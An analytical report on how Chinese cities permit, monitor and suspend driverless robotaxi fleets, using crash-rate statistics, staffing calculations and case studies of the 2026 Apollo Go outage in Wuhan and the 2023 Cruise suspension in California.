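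A vehicle with no one in the driver's seat may still carry a safety officer, who watches it and steps in when needed. The officer may first move to another seat, as on Shanghai's port lorries, and only later to a remote desk.

In Pingshan, a company that removes the safety operator from its vehicles has to repeat part of the sequence. It starts again with road tests, moves on to demonstrations and only then charges fares.

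### Permission to charge

The four cities differ most at the paid stage. Beijing calls it a road application pilot and requires a further safety assessment, Shanghai calls it demonstration operation, and Shenzhen's regulations let the city and its districts run commercial pilots.

Companies can also start charging fares before or after they remove the driver, or do both at the same time. In Wuhan, Baidu's 2022 permit covered paid rides with no driver. In Pingshan, a company can run a paid pilot with a person still at the wheel.

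Pingshan requires evidence about both the company and each car for an ordinary paid pilot. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the company needs at least 30,000 kilometres of demonstrations or paid pilots anywhere in China, or 10,000 kilometres of automated demonstrations in Pingshan itself. Each car generally needs 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of demonstration on the proposed roads. Offences and crashes can block the application, although the rules make exceptions for some companies that have corrected the problem.

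Another Shenzhen district, Longhua, has proposed far more demanding conditions. Under its draft, a company would need at least 24 months and one million kilometres of tests and demonstrations in China or abroad, including 100,000 kilometres in Shenzhen. It could not have been responsible for any crash that killed or seriously injured someone. Its application would also have to state the fares. A large operator could draw on its record elsewhere to meet these conditions, but a newcomer with five cars would need years.

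### How long five cars would take in Pingshan

Pingshan's rules of May 2026 set three testing requirements for a company that wants to run a paid driverless service. Before operating any car with the driver's seat empty, the company generally needs 15,000 kilometres of road tests in the district, and up to five matching cars may pool their distance. Before its first driverless demonstration, it needs 8,000 kilometres of driverless road tests. Before its first paid driverless pilot, each car needs 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of driverless demonstration.

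The summary in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* mentions pooling only for the 15,000 kilometres. Five cars need 1,600 kilometres each if they may also pool the 8,000, and 8,000 each, or 40,000 in all, if they may not. The table shows both cases, assuming that every car drives ten hours a day at an average of 20 kilometres an hour, slightly faster than the Shanghai average of 18. Each car covers 200 kilometres a day, so it reaches 1,000 kilometres well before 240 hours, and the five together cover 1,000 kilometres a day.

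| Step | Requirement | Driving days if cars pool the 8,000 km | Driving days if each car must drive 8,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road tests with a person in the driver's seat | 15,000 km, pooled | 15 | 15 |
| Driverless road tests | 8,000 km | 8 | 40 |
| Driverless demonstration | 1,000 km for each car | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 28,000 or 60,000 km | 28 | 60 |

A company without the 30,000-kilometre record may also have to complete 10,000 kilometres of demonstrations in Pingshan, which would add at most ten days. The driving would therefore take between four and ten weeks. Applications and reviews would add to this and could easily take longer than the driving. A company with only one car could not pool kilometres across vehicles, and would need 75 days for the first 15,000 kilometres alone.

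### What a clean record proves

Suppose the five cars complete the 15,000 kilometres without a crash. How dangerous could they still be?

If crashes happen independently and at a constant average rate of *r* per kilometre, the probability of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−*rn*). When *r* equals 3/*n*, this probability is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, so a car with a crash rate of 3/*n* or higher would have at most a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a crash. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on the crash rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

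For 15,000 kilometres the bound is 3/15,000, or one crash per 5,000 kilometres. The clean record makes a higher rate unlikely, but it is compatible with a crash every 10,000 kilometres, which is far too often for a taxi. The 8,000 kilometres of driverless tests, if pooled, rule out only rates above about one per 2,700 kilometres. Even the million kilometres in Longhua's draft would give a bound of one per 333,000 kilometres, and only for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone and for which the company was responsible.

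Deaths are so rare that a test fleet would have to drive very long distances to show how self-driving cars compare with human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated those distances. American roads then had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, or one per 148 million kilometres. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles, about 440 million kilometres, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. To show that self-driving cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 500 years.

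Although fleets have grown since 2016, Beijing's totals for July 2026 imply that test vehicles in all of China had driven only about 220 million kilometres, half of what Kalra and Paddock's easier comparison would require. That figure also combines different companies, vehicles and software versions, and much of the driving was done with a person ready to take over.

Testing how often a vehicle has less serious crashes takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock put the American rate of reported crashes at 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles (about 2.5 million kilometres) without a crash would be enough to show that a vehicle does no worse. Pingshan's 15,000 kilometres is about 0.6 per cent of that. China's industry plan for 2026 to 2030 aims for automated vehicles that are substantially safer than human drivers, but the permit distances are too short to show whether a company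 has met that goal.

### Why the real evidence is weaker still

The calculation assumes a constant crash rate, but a software update can change that rate. If the new version drives differently, the old version's kilometres strictly no longer count, and the company has to start again from zero. It could carry the old distance over only by assuming that the new version is no worse, which is what the test was meant to check.

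If the company updates its software every month, five cars drive about 30,000 kilometres on each version, so the bound on that version's crash rate never falls below one crash per 10,000 kilometres. A fleet of 400 cars, about the size of Apollo Go's in Wuhan in 2024, would cover 2.4 million kilometres in a month. That is nearly enough to check whether a version has a higher crash rate than American drivers reported, but far too little to compare death rates. Some updates are minor, and most of the earlier evidence still applies after them, so someone has to judge which updates matter. Shanghai requires approval for the larger ones.

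The safety officer in the driver's seat can prevent a crash by braking in time, so the first 15,000 kilometres test the car and the officer together. Pingshan's separate distance for driverless tests therefore makes good sense, even though 8,000 kilometres is short. Officials would learn more about the software from the number of times a person had to take over than from the number of crashes.

Test conditions also matter. Five cars could finish their 15,000 kilometres in 15 days without driving in heavy rain. A company that only needs to reach a total has an incentive to choose quiet roads and good weather, and Shenzhen's graded roads remove only part of that incentive. Failures are also not always independent. More than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped together in Wuhan in March 2026, and a test with five cars could not have shown how that would affect the city's traffic.

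Companies can test some rare situations in simulation. In January 2026 China issued its first national standard for simulation tests, GB/T 47025-2026, to address risks that road tests cannot fully cover. A simulator can replay a scene, such as a child running into the road, thousands of times with small variations. But it can only include situations that someone has thought of or recorded, and its results depend on how closely the simulated sensors and people behave like real ones.

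### Why staged distances are still useful

None of this makes the thresholds pointless. They are poor evidence that a car is safe but fairly good at exposing one that is plainly unsafe. The same formula gives the chance that a fault will appear at least once in 15,000 kilometres:

| Average distance between appearances of the fault | Chance of seeing it in 15,000 km |
|---|---|
| 1,000 km | Over 99.9% |
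| 5,000 km | 95% |
| 50,000 km | 26% |
| 1,000,000 km | 1.5% |

A car that misjudges a common type of junction will almost certainly do so during the test, probably with someone there to brake.

The stages also limit how many people a hidden fault can affect. If a fault appears once every 5,000 kilometres, five cars will encounter it about three times in a 15-day, 15,000-kilometre test. A fleet of 400 would encounter it about 16 times a day and would cover the test's full distance in about two hours.

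A fixed distance is also practical, because officials can check it against the monitoring data and apply it equally to every company. That leaves less room for favouritism in a city keen to attract the industry. But officials or the public may mistake the number for proof of safety. A company that has met Pingshan's thresholds has qualified for a larger trial, and the results of that trial have to justify letting it run hundreds of cars.

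This suggests tying the size of a fleet to the distance it has driven without a fault, as Shenzhen's draft partly did by capping a company's first driverless fleet. The rule of three can help set that distance. By this rule, a company needs to drive 300,000 kilometres to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears on average once every 100,000. Ten cars, the draft's cap for passenger vehicles, would take 150 days to cover that distance if each drove 200 kilometres a day.

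## Supervising driverless vehicles in service

A city that lets a fleet grow according to its record needs to see that record as it builds up. Shanghai's measures of October 2026 therefore require companies to send the city live data and to ask before changing important software. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the measures cover Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles but exclude functional driverless vehicles such as delivery machines.

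In Shanghai, a city data platform does most of the monitoring of driverless cars. The company's remote safety officers step in when a car gets into trouble, and a recorder inside the car keeps evidence of what happened.

Even with a live feed from every car, a city mostly does not control the cars. The closest thing to direct official control is in the consultation draft of the measures, which requires a car with no safety officer aboard to be able to receive emergency instructions from the traffic police.

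### What the city sees

Shanghai has collected live data from test cars for years. Under the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's 2021 measures, which the new measures replaced, a monitoring device sent the city each car's position, speed and acceleration, and the state of the automated system and the driver. When nobody is in the driver's seat, officials need to know more about the car's surroundings and the remote staff.

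The 2026 draft describes a live data stream on how the vehicle is running and separate data on safety events. These events include collisions, moments when a collision was likely, and cases where the automated system switches off, asks a person to take over, starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre or fails seriously. For each event, the company must upload the raw sensor views, the car's position and movements, and the driving commands, after removing personal and secret information.

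Takeovers and near misses are useful to officials because they happen far more often than crashes. Under the draft, a technical service body also reviews the data before a company moves up a stage. It checks which situations the cars have encountered and how they performed on roads with different levels of risk, so kilometres on quiet roads should count for less.

According to the Shanghai working group's report for 2025, companies must send the platform vehicle data, video and the commands that remote staff give. Certain events trigger video uploads, and the platform also takes frames at regular intervals. Geofencing, which compares a car's position with a digital boundary, shows whether the car has left its approved area. The platform raises alerts for vehicle faults, difficult traffic and delays in remote operation, and it also monitors the remote operators.

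The city also uses AI to look for rule-breaking and analyse accidents, and it produces a safety check-up report for each company. It turns safety conduct into a credit score, though the working group's report gives neither the formula nor the consequences of a low score. Such a score could help a small office decide which company to inspect first. But if human takeovers lowered the score, for instance, a company might discourage its staff from intervening.

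It is unclear how complete the platform is. Weeks after the date on the report, Sun Yin, the company chairman who wanted one-stop approval in Changning, called for a tracking platform that would "monitor cars in real-time, assign IDs and flag potential safety risks", Lu reported. He may have wanted a local version of the city's existing platform, or that platform may do less than the official account suggests.

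Under the final measures, a company must suspend its activity if the data stop or become abnormal, and may resume only after dealing with the problem. The draft also barred companies from disconnecting the monitoring system themselves and required the technical service body to confirm that the system was working again. Officials can easily notice when a car stops sending data, but it is harder for them to detect that an awkward event is missing from data that keep arriving, even with the automatic quality checks that the working group mentions.

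Companies also send written reports. Those running road tests report every June and December, and those running demonstrations report every quarter.

### Who steps in when a car gets stuck

In the working group's order of response, the car first tries to reach a safe state by itself, then a remote officer takes over, and then the platform and staff on the ground help. The car has to act first because the remote officer depends on a communications link. If that link fails, the city may lose its live view just as the company loses control. The draft therefore requires a backup control link, and storage in the car for data it cannot send.

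The draft treats the remote officer as a driver. The officer needs a licence for the type of vehicle, at least three years' driving experience, and no record of drink-driving or of responsibility for a crash that killed or seriously injured someone. The officer must also know how to use the remote-control platform. Jiangmen, a smaller city in Guangdong province, requires 40 hours of professional training and 50 hours of practice in controlling test vehicles remotely.

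By default, Shanghai requires one remote officer for each vehicle that has no safety officer aboard. A company can ask the joint working group to relax this ratio, but only to one officer for every three vehicles at most. Jiangmen starts with one officer for every three vehicles and allows the ratio to be adjusted later.

The ratio of safety officers to cars largely determines whether driverless taxis save any labour. With one officer per car, a company needs as many people on duty as an ordinary taxi firm with the same number of cars on the road. If each officer supervised three cars, 64 officers could cover all 192 vehicles that Shanghai had licensed for demonstration operation by the end of 2025, provided all of them ran without staff on board.

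Whether one officer is enough for three cars depends partly on how often two of them need help at once. If each car needs help for 1 per cent of its running time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two need help at a given moment is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. That is roughly one minute in every 56 hours, which seems tolerable if the waiting car has already stopped somewhere safe.

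The calculation fails when one fault stops many cars at once, as in Wuhan in March 2026. If 100 cars stop together, 34 officers have about three each to help. At five minutes per car, the third car in each group waits ten minutes for help to start, and longer if the fault has also cut the remote link. So the ratio works reasonably well for ordinary breakdowns but poorly when the whole fleet fails.

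Under the final measures, if a vehicle with no safety officer aboard cannot continue, the company must send staff to the scene within 15 minutes of the failure. The draft had allowed two hours.

The number of crews a company needs depends on whether the 15-minute deadline is for setting out or for arriving. The summary in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* refers to dispatching staff, which suggests setting out. If crews had to arrive in that time, one averaging 18 kilometres an hour could travel at most 4.5 kilometres and cover at most about 64 square kilometres. An area the size of Apollo Go's in Wuhan, more than 3,000 square kilometres, would need at least 47 crews on standby. If crews only have to set out in that time, the company can keep far fewer of them, but a car may block a junction for much longer.

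The deadline applies to road tests and demonstration application. The draft leaves the conduct of demonstration operation, the paid stage, to separate city rules. Under its *Implementing Rules for Demonstration Operation* (2022), the Shanghai Transport Commission confirms the company's safety declaration, then tracks and assesses the service.

### Approving changes to the software

New software can make a car's earlier record out of date, so Shanghai's final measures require a company to get the joint working group's approval before making a material change, such as one to the software system, key components or design operating conditions. The company must then amend its safety self-declaration.

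Under the draft, the technical service body would first inspect the changed vehicle and then test it in motion, choosing tests to suit the change. If the vehicle passed, the working group would consider the application and put the change on file.

During road tests and demonstration application, a software update needs only paperwork if it does not substantially alter the software's architecture, add an automated-driving function or change the design operating conditions. During demonstration operation, however, the final measures require prior approval for software updates in general.

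These criteria suit conventional software better than a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data. A company could retrain a network on new examples without changing its architecture, functions or operating conditions. The car might then behave differently at junctions, yet the update could still count as small. Officials would learn more by comparing how the old and new versions drive, for example by running both through the same simulated scenes.

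Approving every update in a paid service closes this gap but requires many reviews. If each of the 13 consortia in demonstration operation at the end of 2025 made one update a month, there would be 156 reviews a year. If the rule also covers urgent repairs, a company that has found a dangerous fault must either keep the faulty version on the road while it waits for approval or take the cars out of service. Taking them out of service is clearly safer, but it costs the company money for as long as the review lasts.

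Other places require less. In Shenzhen, manufacturers or sellers of registered Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles must file updates to automated-driving functions with the industry authorities. Chongqing's law of September 2026 requires updates to be adequately validated and, where necessary, permitted or filed. A mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, also covers how manufacturers manage updates, and has applied since July 2026 to new vehicle types submitted for approval.

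### Supervision in Shenzhen, Beijing and Wuhan

Shenzhen has extended the data link beyond trial fleets to vehicles in ordinary use. Under the traffic police's registration measures, a manufacturer or seller must connect a Level 3 or Level 4 vehicle to a government supervision platform before the police will register it. Pingshan and Longgang add their own duties. Longgang accepts a safety officer either aboard or at a remote desk, provided that person can take control.

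Under Beijing's 2020 trial rules, the outside organisation that received applications also collected the test data, so it could easily compare what a company had promised with what its cars did. This also made officials dependent on the organisation's judgement.

Wuhan's law covers infrastructure that links vehicles, roads and remote computers. Roadside cameras and radar could let officials observe a car independently of its operator and check the operator's data. Two cities in Zhejiang province, Jiaxing and Huzhou, already let investigators use verified data from roadside equipment as evidence of traffic offences and crashes.

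### The recorder inside the car

After a crash, investigators often first need to know whether a person or the automated system was driving. GB 44497-2024, a mandatory national standard in force since 1 January 2026, requires a recorder that stores data about the system's operation and events such as failures. It complements the ordinary event data recorder that many cars already carry, which captures the crash itself. Shenzhen had its own recommended standard for automated-driving recorders in 2023, a year before the national one was published.

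Some local rules specify what the recorder must keep. Xinjiang's measures of September 2026 require a recorder that meets the national standard and saves at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash or system failure. The data must be stored for at least a year. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.25 kilometres in 90 seconds, so the recording is long enough to show whether the system had been misreading the road well before the collision. Chongqing also requires the record to include video from inside and outside the vehicle.

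The recorder and the live feed serve different but overlapping purposes. A live feed can have gaps when the signal is weak, and a city may collect only the data it needs for alerts. A recorder in the car keeps working without a connection, but remote staff cannot use it to prevent a crash. Where both exist, investigators can compare them, and any difference would need explaining.

Courts can now demand these records under guidance on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026. If a court needs the data to establish the cause of a crash, it can order manufacturers, sellers, operators or anyone else who controls the data to hand over true and complete records. This should help an injured person, who otherwise has to argue with a company that holds most of the evidence, but only once a case has reached court.

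### Who can check the data

Shanghai's data is available mainly to officials and the technical bodies they appoint. MIIT also plans a standard for exchanging safety-event data, which would connect company platforms to a national platform. None of this lets a resident, journalist or independent researcher check how safe a particular robotaxi company is.

Shanghai's published report for 2025 omits the number of robotaxi crashes, remote takeovers and alerts, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate from its totals of vehicles and orders. Beijing must publish its yearly assessment, but the assessment does not have to compare companies.

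California has been more open. Its Department of Motor Vehicles has long posted companies' crash reports online, along with yearly reports on disengagements, in which a test driver or the system itself ended automated driving. In a comparison that describes American rules as of January 2026, Ahsan and colleagues rate California's programme as the most elaborate and prescriptive of the permit systems they studied, with detailed reporting duties. The federal government separately requires crash reports for vehicles with automated driving systems.

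Public disengagement figures are easy to misread. A cautious company that tells its drivers to take over early will report more disengagements than a careless one, and a company that tests on empty roads will report fewer. Publishing the figures may even tempt companies to delay takeovers. Crash reports are harder to manipulate, and outsiders can compare them with police records or news coverage. Shanghai's regulator has raw sensor data and video of near misses, which are much better evidence for judging a system than California's public reports. But Californians can use those reports to challenge their regulator's judgement, while Shanghai residents have little information with which to challenge theirs.

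Chinese rules give two main reasons for keeping the detailed data closed. The first is privacy, since the cameras record passengers and passers-by. The second is national security, since cars that measure their surroundings precisely are also surveying them, and China restricts who may make maps. Shanghai's surveying regulations, in force since October 2026, require geographic data that cars collect for mapping to go directly to firms qualified to make navigation maps. National guidance on sending vehicle data abroad lists 27 categories of important data. Companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because detailed logs could show rivals how a system makes decisions.

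These are good reasons to withhold video and exact routes, but they hardly apply to a table of crashes. Shanghai already removes sensitive details from some driving data and makes the result available to firms that train AI models. The city also promotes the industry it supervises, so outside checks would be more useful there than under a regulator with no stake in the industry's growth. Demonstration companies already report to the city every quarter, and publishing each company's kilometres, crashes and remote takeovers on the same schedule would not reveal faces or maps.

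## Reporting an incident, suspending a fleet and letting it return

Cities also set deadlines of hours and days for reporting serious crashes, because quarterly reports are far too slow. Their rules are fairly precise about what a company must do on the first day, but vaguer about who may suspend a whole fleet and what the company must show before its cars can return to the road. Wuhan had to decide both questions in practice in 2026, after about 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on its roads in one evening, but published very little about how it did so.

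### The first day after a crash

Under Shanghai's 2026 draft measures, a company must stop its activity immediately if an airbag or another single-use safety device is triggered, such as a belt tensioner or a pop-up bonnet that protects pedestrians. It must also stop if someone is hurt or killed, or if the event has a "social impact". The company must then send the facts to the joint working group within 24 hours and an analysis within five days. The final measures keep the immediate stop and the duty to report, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Pingshan's May 2026 rules also require companies to report crashes. The deadline is reportedly 12 hours, or one hour if the consequences are serious.

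Social impact is harder to judge than an airbag opening, which the car's own equipment can show, or an injury, which is usually obvious. A hundred cars can block a ring road for two hours without opening an airbag or hurting anyone, and the draft does not specify how long a jam must last or how widely a video must be shared to count. It also does not specify how much the company must stop. For a firm with 400 cars, "activity" could mean the one car in the crash, every car on that route or the whole fleet.

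Five days is enough time to read the logs and replay the event, but it may not be enough to find out why a neural network misread a scene or to get an answer from the supplier of a faulty part. The five-day analysis presumably covers mostly what happened, with the causes found later.

### Who investigates and who can order a stop

The company investigates first, because it has the logs and the engineers. Under Shanghai's draft, it must analyse the cause and promptly remove the hazard. The traffic police decide who was responsible for a collision, as they do with ordinary cars. District governments handle emergencies in their own areas and may hire technical bodies to assess the risk. The draft does not create an independent investigator like those many countries use for air crashes, so the inquiry is left to a company that wants its cars back on the road and a city that wants the industry,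 and both have some reason to hope for a mild finding.

Shanghai's working group may summon a company for a talk and order it to correct any of nine kinds of breach, including running without the required safety officer, changing software without the proper filing, causing a crash and reporting late. If the company refuses or does the work badly, the group must suspend the company's activity until the work is done. The group must end the trial if the company cannot remove a safety hazard, has a serious crash, hides an accident or submits false data. A company can also lose its trial by leaving it idle without good reason.

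These steps do not fit a large unexplained failure well, because the company has not refused to fix anything and nobody yet knows whether it can remove the hazard. The working group could cite "major safety risk", but the draft lists that as a ground for ending the trial, and the group may only want to pause it. In practice, a company that has just stranded its passengers would probably stop if an official asked, but there may then be no written order for other companies or the public to read.

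The draft also gives little detail on how a suspended company can resume operating. An ordinary suspension ends when the company has corrected the breach. A company must also stop after an airbag deployment, an injury or a social impact, but the draft sets no conditions for restarting in those cases. The guide that MIIT and three other ministries wrote for the separate 2023 national pilot devotes a part to suspension and withdrawal, but the guide covers only the vehicles in that pilot.

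### The evening of 31 March 2026 in Wuhan

Apollo Go cars began to stop on main roads and elevated expressways across Wuhan at 20:57, according to the police notice that TechNode reported. Some stood in the fast lane with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, in a video quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A later Chinese article, *Apollo Go's Hundred Days of Standstill in Wuhan* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100.

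*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026) describes one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on a raised section of the Third Ring Road. He called customer service repeatedly and got no answer, while the app still showed his trip as under way. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors worked, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, and the company offered him two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

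Passengers' accounts of the emergency button differ. TechNode reported that the buttons failed and that some passengers had to call the police. One passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *Users Find Apollo Go Bookable in Parts of Wuhan* (2026) reached an agent within seconds, was told that the network was at fault and got out. The technology desk of the news site ifeng (2026) reported that another passenger pressed the button many times and was cut off each time. Perhaps the agents were overwhelmed and only the first callers got through.

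The reports also differ on collisions. The police said that nobody was hurt, and news reports of their statement mention no crashes. TechNode reported several rear-end collisions, the hundred-days article repeats this, and Wang Zhen mentions online videos of cars hit from behind. The accounts are compatible if the crashes were minor, but no official count seems to exist. The difference would matter under Shanghai's draft, because a single opened airbag would trigger the reporting deadline regardless of social impact.

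Police officers and company staff went from car to car, helped people out and had the vehicles towed. They finished in the early hours of 1 April. The longest wait passengers reported was just under two hours, so either the cars stopped at different times during the evening or the press missed some longer waits.

### What stopped the cars

The police's preliminary view was that a "system failure" caused the outage. That phrase covers almost anything from a bad software update to a cut cable.

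Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang Zhen that the link between the cars and the company's central computers had probably broken down, and that a fault in the driving software was less likely. The hundred-days article states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk manoeuvre, and that they stopped where they were. The recorded message and the customer service agents also mentioned the network. The fault probably lay somewhere in this area, but none of this is an official finding, and one detail fits badly. Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, so at least that car could apparently still receive help. The central service may have failed while the mobile connection stayed up, or the connection may have come back for some cars before others.

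If the data link was the cause, the cars reacted poorly. A car that loses its data connection still has its cameras and other sensors, so it can see the hard shoulder and should be able to drive to it, as Zhu said the cars ideally would have done. Shanghai's draft requires a car to be able to change lanes as part of its minimal-risk manoeuvre. According to the hundred-days article, the national safety standard then nearing approval would require a car to cope by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

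Pulling over is sometimes unsafe, as it was in the 2023 Cruise case in California. A car therefore has to identify what has gone wrong before choosing whether to stop or move, rather than respond to every fault in the same way.

On 2 April, Wuhan's transport bureau said that an investigation into the cause had begun and that officials would publish the findings and the company's corrections. FintecDaily reported in September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or the repairs. The city does not appear to have published its findings by the end of November either, and there is no public record of a penalty. Nobody outside the company and the government can therefore tell whether the fault was specific to Baidu or is shared by other fleets.

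On 18 August, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its booking app. The notice describes the technology as still in the test and validation stage and lists network faults, communication failures, hacking and power cuts among the known risks. Passengers accept these risks by ordering a ride. A passenger stuck on a ring road may reasonably feel that the company should bear that risk.

### A hundred calls at once

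When 100 cars stop together, each remote officer has a queue of about three cars. A company could shorten the queue by letting officers from the rest of the fleet help. But if the data link has failed, adding remote officers will not help, and all 100 cars may need a person at the scene.

A company that plans for ordinary breakdowns will have far too few people for this. Suppose a fleet has 400 cars, each car needs a crew once every 50 days, and each job takes half an hour including the journey. The crews then get eight calls a day, and if the cars run ten hours a day, an average of 0.4 cars are stuck at any moment. When breakdowns are independent, the number of stuck cars roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare, unconnected events. The chance that more than two cars are stuck at once is then about 0.8 per cent, so two crews would be enough more than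 99 per cent of the time. The chance that ten or more are stuck at once is about one in 50 billion.

Based on that calculation alone, two crews would be enough. The table shows how long different numbers of crews would take to clear 100 cars that stopped at the same time, again at half an hour per car. It would take at least 47 crews to be able to reach any point in an area the size of Apollo Go's in Wuhan within 15 minutes.

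| Crews on duty | Cars for the busiest crew | Time until the last car is clear |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 hours |
| 10 | 10 | 5 hours |
| 25 | 4 | 2 hours |
| 47 | 3 | 1.5 hours |
| 100 | 1 | 30 minutes |

Half an hour is probably optimistic, because the crews have to drive through the jams that the stopped cars cause. Even with that figure, the table suggests that no sensible number of crews solves the problem. Keeping 100 crews on standby for a fleet of 400 would cost nearly as much as putting a driver in every fourth car. It is much cheaper to make the cars clear the lane themselves and to limit how many depend on the same server or receive the same update on the same day.

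When a company has too few crews to deal with stranded robotaxis, the public emergency services have to help. In Wuhan, police helped passengers out of the cars. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and robotaxis from the American company Waymo, which had 800 to 1,000 cars there, blocked roads. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, later complained that police and rescue staff were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, calls the San Francisco incident probably the closest parallel to Wuhan. A company does not pay for the police who rescue its passengers, so it has less reason than it should to prevent these incidents.

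### The freeze on new permits

On 14 April, two weeks after the outage, MIIT and the ministries of public security and transport held a meeting on road tests and demonstrations. They told local authorities to carry out self-checks, correct any problems they found and improve their emergency response, according to CGTN (2026), China's state international broadcaster. Its report mentions no halt to permits.

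Bloomberg reported a halt on 29 April, in a story The Star published as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. People familiar with the matter, who would not be named, told Bloomberg that the halt applied to Level 4 vehicles and blocked new tests, larger fleets and expansion to new cities. They said it was unclear how long it would last. The three ministries did not reply to Bloomberg's questions. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally, and Pony.ai added that its preparations for Changsha and Hangzhou were going to plan.

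Both the freeze and its end became known through leaks. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* relays a report in Singapore's Straits Times, again based on unnamed sources, that some cities had resumed issuing permits and that Momenta's approval in Shenzhen was among the first. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported the same news by 23 July, so the halt lasted about three months at most in those cities.

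Pingshan's scheme and Shenzhen's revised city rules took effect in the meantime, so officials were expanding what companies could apply for while, according to Bloomberg, nobody could get a new permit. The revision of the national traffic law also reached the legislature in August. The OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) presents the revision as a result of the outage, but that summary is machine-written, and a draft of 170 articles must have been in preparation well before March.

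### How Apollo Go came back to Wuhan

It is unclear when Apollo Go's service in Wuhan stopped. Customer service confirmed a citywide suspension on 1 April, but an agent had also told Wang Zhen's outlet that operations had resumed, and TechNode wrote that they were gradually resuming. On 26 June, Wang Tiemei (2026) wrote in *Sixty Days after the Breakdown, Wuhan Calls for Apollo Go* that residents had last seen the cars on the road nearly two months earlier, around the end of April. Perhaps some cars kept driving without passengers, or the service resumed briefly before the authorities halted it again.

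In early July most of the cars stood under covers in remote car parks. On 3 August, ifeng's technology desk reported that people could book rides again in the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang. These districts are mainly outlying areas with lighter traffic, where another failure would do less damage. FintecDaily found that users in the development zone completed trips, while some in Caidian placed orders that no car accepted.

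The position was still unclear three months later. Around the time of Baidu's results on 16 November, Wuhan officials told a resident that Apollo Go was running road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot. Huxiu's *Can Wuhan's Robotaxi Model Go National?* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, reports this answer and also says that some areas had gradually resumed service. If the officials used the terms in their usual sense, the company has gone back to the first permit stage in the city where it once ran more than 400 driverless cars. That would be reasonable, since the company has had to repair the system and the earlier record no longer describes it. But road tests do not normally carry the public, so it is unclear what permission allowed people to ride in August.

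The suspension probably cost Baidu far more than any fine would have. Apollo Go does not publish its fleet size or its income per car, but Pony.ai has reported that its newest robotaxis in Shenzhen each earned an average of 338 yuan a day. If 400 cars in Wuhan had earned the same, Baidu would have lost about 17 million yuan from 1 April to 3 August, more than 30 times the largest fine in Shenzhen for testing without permission. Baidu kept growing elsewhere, and its driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026.

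### Earlier stops in Wuhan and Zhuzhou

The 2026 freeze was at least the second that followed trouble with Apollo Go. In July 2024 one of its cars hit a pedestrian in Wuhan who, by later accounts, had crossed on a red light. The outlet TMTPost counted 324 messages about the service on the city's public message board at the time. Residents complained of cars that sat still at green lights, ran red lights or stopped mid-turn. The development zone's administration replied that the car in question was a test vehicle being adjusted and that the traffic police would regularly raise the problems with the company.

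Residents also protested because they feared for taxi drivers' jobs. Bloomberg reported that regulators froze approvals in late 2024 to calm the protesters and resumed approvals in early 2025. Those dates fit the description of Beijing's and Wuhan's new laws as the end of a "cooling period". The freeze had little to do with any particular fault in the cars, so the companies could not end it by repairing something and had to wait.

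An accident in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, was worse than any in Wuhan but led to a much narrower response. Hello, a company best known for shared bicycles, began a robotaxi trial there in August 2025. According to FintecDaily, one of its cars was in a collision that November and did not stop straight away. In December a Hello car hit a pedestrian, who ended up under it. The service was then suspended, and the city's public hotline had no date for its return. There are no reports that other cities stopped issuing permits.

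A car that keeps driving after a collision has failed to notice or understand it, and that fault can turn a minor accident into a fatal one. If the November crash did not lead to a suspension, Zhuzhou missed its best chance to prevent the December one. Shanghai's draft would have required a suspension in November only if someone was hurt, a safety device was triggered or officials saw a social impact.

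### California's suspension of Cruise

California had faced a similar accident two years earlier. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which was its minimal-risk manoeuvre, and dragged the woman underneath it for 20 feet (about six metres). It would have done less harm by staying where it was, whereas the cars in Wuhan would have done much less harm by moving aside.

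On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless tests and driverless service, saying that the vehicles were not safe for the public to share the road with and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said the company had at first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. General Motors later admitted failings, as Fortune (2024) reported.

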